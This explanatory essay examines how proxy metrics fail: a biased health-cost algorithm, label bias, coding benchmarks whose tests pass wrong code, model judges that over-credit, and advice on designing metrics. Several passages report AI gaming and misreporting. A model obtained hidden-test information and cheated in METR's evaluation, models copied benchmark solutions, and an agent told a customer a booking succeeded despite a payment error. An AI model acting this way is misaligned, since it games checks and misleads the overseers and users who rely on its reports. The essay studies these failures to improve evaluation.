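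The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the maker kept the model's design but trained it to predict an index of both health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to use the results in a future version of the product.

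### How a tight proxy can be wrong for one group

An invented example shows why a correlation may not reveal this kind of error. Suppose 10% of patients belong to group B and the rest to group A. Need has the same normal distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals need plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. In the biased version, the proxy is also 0.5 lower for everyone in group B, because they receive less care at the same level of illness.

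| | Unbiased proxy | Biased proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with need, all patients | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with need, within each group | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Group B's share of the top 3% of scores | 10% | 3.4% |
| How much sicker group B is at the same score | 0 | 0.43 |

The bias removes about two-thirds of the group B patients who would otherwise be selected, but lowers the overall correlation by only 0.01. Measuring the correlation separately in each group doesn't reveal the bias, because a constant shift doesn't change the correlation within a group.

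Making the proxy less noisy doesn't help either. If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the biased proxy's overall correlation with need rises to 0.98, so a designer who followed the usual advice would choose it. But group B's share of the top 3% falls slightly, to 3.2%, and the gap in need at equal scores grows to 0.50.

The hospital's figures may reflect the same effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the cost model trained on the hospital's own patients, compared with 17.7% under the commercial score. But the two models also differed in other ways, so better cost prediction may not explain the difference.

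The check that does reveal the problem is to compare the goal across groups at equal proxy scores:

$$E[\text{goal} \mid \text{score}, A] = E[\text{goal} \mid \text{score}, B]$$

If the two averages differ, the same score means different things for the two groups. This check requires measuring the goal, but a sample of patients can be enough. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a label. That is plausible for tests that measure only how reliably a label is recorded or how well a model predicts it, but cost would have failed a test comparing the two groups' health at equal scores.

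### When adding predictors makes the selection worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available predictor can worsen its results when the label differs systematically from the goal. Designers often include every predictor because extra information should improve the model's predictions.

In an example about crime, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

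Let Y be the goal, Y′ the label, X the predictors already in the model and Z the one the designer might add. For a model that is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of the goal if

$$E[\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \leq 0 < E[\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

or if the same holds with the signs reversed. In words, among people who look the same on the other predictors, a higher Z goes with a higher label but not with a higher goal. If the label is just the goal plus independent noise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding predictors generally helps, as the conventional view holds.

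Past spending may or may not help predict a patient's health need. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses and test results, but one patient's care cost more last year. If that patient has easier access to care, past spending predicts future cost without predicting need, and the designer should leave it out. If the patient has a more severe form of the same illness, past spending contains useful information about need. The designer can't tell which explanation is right from cost data alone, and needs either to know how the costs arose or to have a sample in which someone has measured need.

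Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect the real patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 128 predictors describing current health and one with 150, which added past costs and demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. The comparison removes all the extra predictors at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

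A designer who understands the error in a label may be able to model it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does this for diabetes, using diagnosis as the label. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, especially if they have poor access to care. Adding insurance status to an ordinary regression made its predictions of actual diabetes worse. A model that used insurance status to estimate how likely someone with diabetes was to be diagnosed predicted diabetes better than the ordinary regression did, with or without insurance status. But the model relied on prior knowledge about underdiagnosis, and a wrong assumption about underdiagnosis could introduce a new bias.

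Extra predictors can also correct errors in other predictors. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studies a risk model that uses family history of disease, which medical data record less completely for Black patients. Without race as a predictor, the model underestimated Black patients' risk. Among the half of patients with the highest predicted risk, adding race raised the proportion who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. Unlike in the cost example, the main fault was in a predictor rather than the label.

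### Later audits and tests

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the commercial score in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They used the synthetic records, so their results don't show how the product performs today. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35 per patient. The actual average was 1.36.

In this near-perfect average, large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions. It predicted too many for healthier patients. Overall, it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients', partly because 49% of Black patients' records were in the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33% of White patients'. But even within that group,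 the gap was 0.61.

A gap at equal scores can arise even when the label is unbiased, because any imprecise score pulls predictions towards the overall average and so tends to underestimate the needs of a group that is sicker on average. Modenesi and colleagues' results suggest that imprecision was a minor factor here. They trained two models that differed only in their label, and the racial gap was about 0.60 conditions when the label was cost and 0.13 when it was the number of conditions.

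*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a different check for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. A model passes only if it predicts every acceptable measure of the goal better than it predicts something it shouldn't be measuring, such as race. In an example about university admissions, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. A model that fails may still be good, because the test is designed to avoid passing bad models and may reject good ones. Passing doesn't rule out bias either, since the biased proxy in the invented example would probably pass. That proxy tracks need very closely and is a poor guide to which group a patient belongs to.

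Designers may not need much data to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) using 1,024 records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

Such a comparison covers only the groups the designer thinks to include. Modenesi and colleagues found that their model trained on cost overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a larger gap than between Black and White patients. They found no such gap in the model trained on chronic conditions.

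## Passing tests as a measure of working software

Software looks easier to measure than health or satisfaction, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Programmers automate this with tests, which run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check that a calendar function returns 29 February as the day after 28 February 2024.

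The goal is code that does what its users need, and the proxy is whether the code passes its tests. Code can pass its tests and still fail its users because tests cover only a small share of possible inputs. For example, a calendar function that passes a test for 2024 may still wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year.

### Why developers rely on tests

Developers of coding models use tests both to train the models and to compare them. A computer can run most tests quickly, and nobody has to read the code. This matters because training involves so many attempts. According to *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which studies ways to judge code without running it, a training run evaluates around 100,000 patches. (A patch is a proposed change to a program.)

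Tests also seem objective. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program, such as a test suite or a maths checker, rather than a reward model trained on people's opinions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rewards can be hacked, contrary to a common assumption, because a checker covers only a narrow part of what the developer wants. A test won't overrate a flattering reply, as a reward model might, but it will pass any code that gives the right answers on the inputs it covers.

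The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, also relies on tests. Its tasks come from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else those tests cover. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

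### Wrong code that passes and right code that fails

A test suite can err by passing incorrect code (a false pass) or failing correct code (a false fail).

False passes are usually the bigger problem in training, because rewarding wrong code makes the model more likely to write similar code. When correct code fails, the model usually just loses a good example to learn from. But false fails can also do harm when a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, because only models that guess or remember the name get the reward.

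False passes matter most on hard tasks, where few patches are correct. Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of a model's patches are correct, 80% of the patches that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, that share falls to 9%. Generating patches until one passes doesn't change these shares.

Program repair tools produced wrong patches that passed their tests long before language models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an analysis of two such tools in which wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they could search a wider range of patches, because they tended to stop at an early patch that passed.

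Wu and colleagues also review an experiment in which a language model revised its code until it passed tests it could see. The visible tests came from another program, and the researchers kept the benchmark's own tests hidden for the final check.

| Model | Stage | Passed visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revising | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revising | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
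| GPT-4o | Before revising | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revising | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The percentages rise only slightly, but the additional passes are much less likely to be correct than the original ones. Each model gained 22 passes on the visible tests, but the number of those passes that failed the hidden tests grew by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so about 60% of the apparent improvement was false. Revising still helped a little, as Claude gained eight patches that passed both sets of tests and GPT-4o gained nine.

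### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never gave, so many valid solutions crashed.
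- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case, the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct code cause this kind of failure, so faulty tasks were much more likely to end up in the audit. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

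The audit also provides little evidence about false passes. If a task's tests were too easy to pass, o3 would probably have passed them every time, so OpenAI wouldn't have selected the task.

Even 16% matters when scores are high. If no model could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Tests that fail correct code can end up rewarding memorization. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means they had been trained on that material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

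OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

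These percentages describe the whole benchmark, but they miss any faulty tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also checks the full set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through, while the agents put this share at 4.1%.

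The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count, and only 482 by the engineers' count. So the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some of these passes may be due to lax tests or lucky guesses, and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

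### Adding more tests

Writing more tests can reduce false passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for the code that the original fix affected. Then it wrote deliberately flawed patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

The 30 top-ranked systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one task, a program had to pass on a database password as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they failed when the password was a number.

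Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct, though Yu and colleagues describe them as incorrect. The language model was given the original fix when it wrote the tests, and in 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests required details of that fix. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand. If they had dropped those 53 tasks instead, the share of rejected patches would have been 15.2%.

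Another study suggests that many of these cases have no clear answer. Wu and colleagues used PatchDiff to search 877 passing patches from three systems for inputs on which a patch and the original fix behaved differently, and found such inputs for 260 patches. When people examined 77 of these, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The problem descriptions often didn't specify what should happen, and without that no test can measure correctness precisely.

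A simpler check in the same study was to run all of each project's existing tests, instead of only the ones the benchmark had selected. This caught 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%). It takes more computing time but needs no new tests, so it seems worth doing even though it misses many errors.

The new tests in *SWE-ABS* cost about $5 for each task they improved, or roughly $1,250 in total, plus the time people spent checking them. That is cheap for a benchmark, but the method is harder to use for training, which involves far more tasks. It also needs a known correct solution to work from.

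Stricter tests can also reject correct code. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers used generated tests to filter patches. Of the patches that passed, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter rejected 80% of the correct patches. A developer with many patches to choose from might accept this, but someone who needs a fix for a particular bug probably wouldn't.

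### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official code. Their approval is closer to the goal than a test result, because they also consider whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged.

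The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR treated 68% as the most a model could be expected to achieve. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests wouldn't have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

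Maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches, some because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Passing tests is therefore a closer proxy when the goal is a quick script for personal use than when it is a large program to be maintained for years, because the designer of a quick script can ignore complaints about style and conventions.

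The comparison also makes the models look worse than they might be in practice, because they had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The original fixes were short, at about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger changes. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it included only models that were the best available when released.

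METR also had maintainers check patches that had failed the tests. They found only one task out of 27 where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. Unlike OpenAI's audit, METR's check didn't select tasks that models kept failing, which may partly explain why the results seem to conflict. A faulty test can also reject a patch that a maintainer would have rejected for other reasons. The sample is also small enough that the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

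Human review takes a lot of work and is inconsistent. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews just to check the tasks. Nobody knows the false-pass rate of human review, because researchers usually treat human judgement as the correct answer. But in a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62% of them.

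### One model, three time horizons

These benchmarks hide their tests from the model so that it can't write code just to fit them, but this works only if the model can't find the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

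METR normally summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
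| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. Leaving out runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

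The usual method suits someone who wants to know what the model will reliably do when given a task. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous the model could be, because it may understate the model's capabilities. For that question, METR relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

METR could reclassify only the cheating it detected. It also notes that how much a model cheats may depend on how the instructions are worded, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model and tasks.

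Developers must therefore keep hidden tests isolated from the model and out of its training data, and replace them when they leak. A hidden test also stops being an independent check once developers use its results to choose or revise the code. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, which it acknowledges takes a lot of resources. Hidden tests can also miss faults. The original SWE-bench Verified tests were hidden from the models when they wrote their patches, but about a fifth of the patches that passed still failed the stronger tests.

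### Model judges and rubrics

Many tasks have no tests, or have tests that would be too slow or risky to run. For example, developers wouldn't cancel a real customer's flight to check whether an AI agent handled the request correctly. They can instead use a language model to judge the work, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria).

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between running tests and using a model judge to check code. Running tests shows what the code does, but each project needs its own working environment, and the results may not distinguish well between patches. A model judge is easier to set up but can be less reliable, and superficial features such as coding style may influence it. *Agentic Interpretation* adds that model judges approve work much more readily than they point out errors, so they may be especially prone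 to false passes.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these false passes by learning the rubric from real outcomes. They first used a generic rubric to judge AI agent runs whose true results they knew. They then showed a language model the misjudged runs and asked it to improve the rubric. After several rounds, they kept the version that did best on a separate set of runs.

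One of the two tests used simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where a program can check whether the agent made the right changes to a database. Of the 62 runs in the final test, 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed.

| Rubric | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed | Share of passes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2 of 10 | 9 of 52 (17%) | 82% |
| Generic, with four examples | 3 of 10 | 17 of 52 (33%) | 85% |
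| Revised from outcomes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 52 (12%) | 75% |

The revised rubric avoided three false passes without wrongly failing any more successful runs. In one of the three, the booking system reported a payment error, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The generic rubric passed this run, apparently because the final message sounded confident, and the revised rubric failed it.

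This is a sensible approach, but the evidence for it is weak. False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues say the revised rubric gives them "about half as often". They present this reduction as the main result, while saying that the improvement in overall accuracy isn't statistically significant. Both results rest on the same three runs, so neither is more certain. In their second test, on simulated online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures.

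Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than overall accuracy, because a false pass can lead a company to release a broken agent, while a false fail only means another attempt. This is reasonable when most attempts succeed, but here most attempts failed. Three-quarters of the runs that passed the revised rubric were failures, so training on its verdicts would mostly reward failed runs.

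The judge had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might do much better. Quinn and colleagues didn't test the method on code or train any agents against the rubric. The rubric's false-pass rate could rise during such training. For example, one criterion requires the customer to confirm the request explicitly, and an agent could learn to get the confirmation without making the change. The rubric is ordinary text, so a designer can look for weaknesses like this before training. During training, the designer could also check the database for a random sample of the runs that the judge passed, to see whether the changes were made.

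## Published guidance on designing metrics, applied to one example

Most published advice on designing metrics is about measuring people, such as teachers, salespeople and scientists, but much of it carries over to AI systems. David Manheim, co-author of the taxonomy of Goodhart failures, sets out a process for choosing a metric in *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023):

1. Understand the system, including what causes what and whom the metric will affect.
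2. State the goal, both immediate and long-term.
3. Decide which properties the metric needs. The usual ones are availability, low cost, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to manipulation.
4. List candidate measures, and note what they fail to capture.
5. Plan how to use them, and look for likely failures with a pre-mortem, in which people imagine how the metric could go wrong.
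6. Set a date for reviewing the metric, and decide what would trigger an earlier review.

The causal step is meant to prevent the causal failures described earlier. For example, if a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts grading students on asking questions, they will ask more, including questions that waste everyone's time. A more closely correlated metric doesn't remove this problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), suggests judging basketball players by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone, but calls this only a partial solution without a clear causal model of ability.

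The process doesn't include a trial of the metric. Designers of AI systems should probably add one before the final step, because they can train a system on a proxy and see what it does, which is much harder to do with a school. A short trial can still miss failures that appear only with larger models or longer training.

### Four remedies and their drawbacks

Manheim's main remedies for gaming are using several metrics, keeping them secret, randomising them and choosing them afterwards.

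Using several metrics reduces the pressure to neglect whatever a single metric leaves out. If a school is judged only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives it a reason to keep art classes. But designers have to check every new measure for loopholes, and extra measures don't help if the same trick, such as cheating on tests, raises all of them.

Secrecy works for exam questions, but people gradually work out what earns rewards, so a secret metric is most useful once. Secrecy also demotivates people who don't understand the underlying goal. A designer can't keep a reward secret from the AI system it is used to train, because training favours whatever scores well, even if nobody describes the metric to the system. A measure can stay secret in this sense only if it is kept out of training.

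Randomising the weights on different measures gives people less reason to game any one of them, but it can seem unfair and makes the incentives fit the goal less well. It probably does little for a system trained to maximise its average reward. If the weights don't depend on what the system does, its average reward is the same as if they were fixed at their averages, so its best strategy is the same too.

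Choosing the metric after seeing the results prevents people from aiming at it in advance, but it delays feedback and lets evaluators pick whichever metric supports the conclusion they wanted. Manheim suggests limiting evaluators to dropping or reweighting measures on a list fixed beforehand, or having an uninvolved third party decide. A developer who chooses a benchmark after seeing several models' scores should take the same precautions.

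Designers can also limit optimisation pressure by setting a threshold to reach instead of rewarding the highest possible score. But people may then treat the threshold as a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

### Simplicity and validity

Software engineers often prefer a single simple metric. SE-ML's *Capture the Training Objective in a Metric that is Easy to Measure*, from a collection of engineering practices for machine learning, warns that complicated metrics mix different measurements and become hard to interpret. A simple metric helps a team communicate and is easier to reconsider when the objective changes.

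Social scientists start by asking whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies methods from social science to computer systems. It uses the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. A measure of a construct needs reliability, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs, and validity, meaning that it captures the construct. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure was probably unreliable.

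*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language-model judges, explains that random errors make a measure unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Low reliability also limits how closely a proxy can correlate with its target. If a judge scores the same replies twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, with independent random errors, its scores can't correlate above 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with anything else. Averaging repeated scores raises this limit.

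Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The questions below apply them to the shop's judge.

| Aspect | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to experienced staff? |
| Content | Does the score cover everything that makes a reply good, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that the shop has already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something irrelevant, such as length? |
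| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes, such as repeat complaints? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what the shop already knows about good replies? |
| Consequential | What happens to customers and staff when the shop uses it? |

The usual advice about correlation mostly concerns convergent validity, and it can mislead even there. A reoffending risk score may agree closely with other scores because they all use arrests as a proxy for crime.

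These three approaches conflict. A single simple metric often has poor content validity. For example, income is easy to understand as a measure of social and economic status, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Manheim's random weights deliberately make a metric less reliable, because the same behaviour can earn different scores. Keeping a metric secret makes it harder for outsiders to test its assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state openly.

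A reasonable compromise is to use a few simple measures, record each one separately and combine them with fixed weights. Training doesn't require a simple reward, but designers need to see which part of the reward is rising and look for loopholes. Both are harder with a complicated index, even one that correlates slightly better with the goal.

### Leaving out part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also gives a theoretical argument for covering every aspect of the goal. It models a world with several features that people value. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy covers only some of the features, though it may measure those perfectly.

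"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if a system maximises a proxy that omits some of the features people value, and settles in a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example that shows how costly this can be. Two features, x and y, are equally valuable, and the system must satisfy

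$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20$$

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose both start at 3, for a total value of 6, and the proxy measures only x. The table extends Neth's example to lower floors for y.

| Floor for y | Final x | Final total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The system gives up more and more of y for almost no gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the final value can be arbitrarily low if an omitted feature's minimum is low enough, no matter how many other features the proxy includes.

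A proxy can correlate closely with the goal even if it omits an important feature. If ten equally important features vary independently in ordinary cases, a proxy that measures nine of them perfectly has a correlation of 0.95 with the total of all ten.

Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that real floors are low enough to cause harm. For example, if both features start at 2 and the floor for y is 0, maximising x raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The theorem's conditions also exclude any goal with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail for those goals too. He proposes a different condition, under which maximising the proxy must eventually do harm if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every possible state in which it reaches that floor is worse than the present.

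Designers can apply this condition by asking whether any improvement in the measured features could make up for the complete loss of an omitted one. For a support assistant, faster replies could never make up for revealing customers' private details to anyone who asks. But the result describes only the end point of optimisation, and a shop that chooses among four drafts may never get close to that point.

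Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the system from changing the omitted features, or regularly updating the proxy to cover whichever features currently matter most. Neth points out that both remedies may require designers to measure features they left out because they couldn't measure them. He more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be difficult if the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

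Adding measures can also backfire if they reward a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or move on to its goal, after which it spends a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes up 1,000 steps, while staying earns 5 points per step. The agent then earns far more by never moving on. Similarly, a shop that rewards its assistant for each useful clarifying question may get an assistant that keeps asking questions.

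### Whether proxies distort values

Some philosophers think that proxies can do harm even when the numbers improve. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two travellers who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't met the step goals on their fitness trackers. Nguyen calls this value capture, in which people with rich and subtle values encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, that comes to dominate their decisions. He writes that we then "buy our values off the rack" and stop adjusting them in light of our own experience.

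Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but doubts that distortion is enough to make a proxy bad overall, because a simplified measure can help people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to use. He asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and offers his results as an explanation of why value capture is often harmful.

His model explains only part of Nguyen's concern. It keeps the true values fixed while the system maximises the proxy, so it can't represent people who come to care about something else. If the travellers became healthier and no longer missed going to the opera, the outcome might be a success under the model, but Nguyen could still object that they had let a device decide what mattered to them.

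Manheim describes managers who forget that a measure is imperfect and start treating it as the goal. A design team that makes the same mistake may stop looking for evidence that its proxy is failing.

### Checking the proxy during training

Designers can get such evidence from a held-back measure, a second measure of the goal that they use only for checking, never for training or selection. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded one while training the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, while the held-back measure was whether the answer was correct.

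On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of replies in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured replies longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and the instructions required the answer at the end, so the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk trained only one model, once, and didn't test it with a higher limit.

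They also computed the correlation between the reward and correctness over a moving window of recent replies. It stayed near zero, was often negative, and ended at −0.02. A designer who had watched this correlation would have had good reason to stop. But the reward seems to have been a poor proxy from the start, rather than a closely correlated one that got worse under optimization.

A moving correlation over 128 replies can also easily come out anywhere from −0.17 to 0.17 when the true correlation is zero. It can fall just because the replies have become more alike, or stay high while their average quality drops, so designers should track the average of the held-back measure too. In this study, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, in a run of 476 steps. The sample is small, but that decline would have justified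 an early pause.

How designers score the held-back measure also matters. During training, Sahoo and Shenk gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. The test results imply that the average score under this rule fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero. The share of correct answers shows the collapse much more clearly.

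Another of their checks, a score for how lawyerly a reply looked, depended mostly on length. Since the reward also favoured length, this score rose close to its maximum and was no longer useful for telling replies apart. A held-back measure needs to stay out of training and also measure something different from the proxy.

Adding correctness to the reward would help, but a small weight wouldn't be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" received a reward of about −1.1, while replies late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would need to be worth more than about 2 points for the bare answer to outscore those replies.

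### Choosing a metric for a support assistant

In this invented example, the shop gets 2,000 questions a day. It wants a metric for choosing the best of 16 draft replies to each question, and later for training its assistant. Replies should solve customers' problems without making false promises or revealing private information.

The shop considers three metrics. The first is an overall score from a language-model judge. The second is a checklist. A language model scores how fully the reply answers the question and follows shop policy, and a program checks that any action the assistant claims to have taken appears in the order database. The third is a score from trained support staff.

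To compare the metrics, senior staff investigate 200 ordinary replies, plus 200 from the top tenth of each metric's scores, and rate how well each reply would solve the problem. The table shows only correlations among replies to the same question.

| Metric | Correlation, ordinary replies | Correlation, top tenth | Top tenth if jointly normal | Cost per reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
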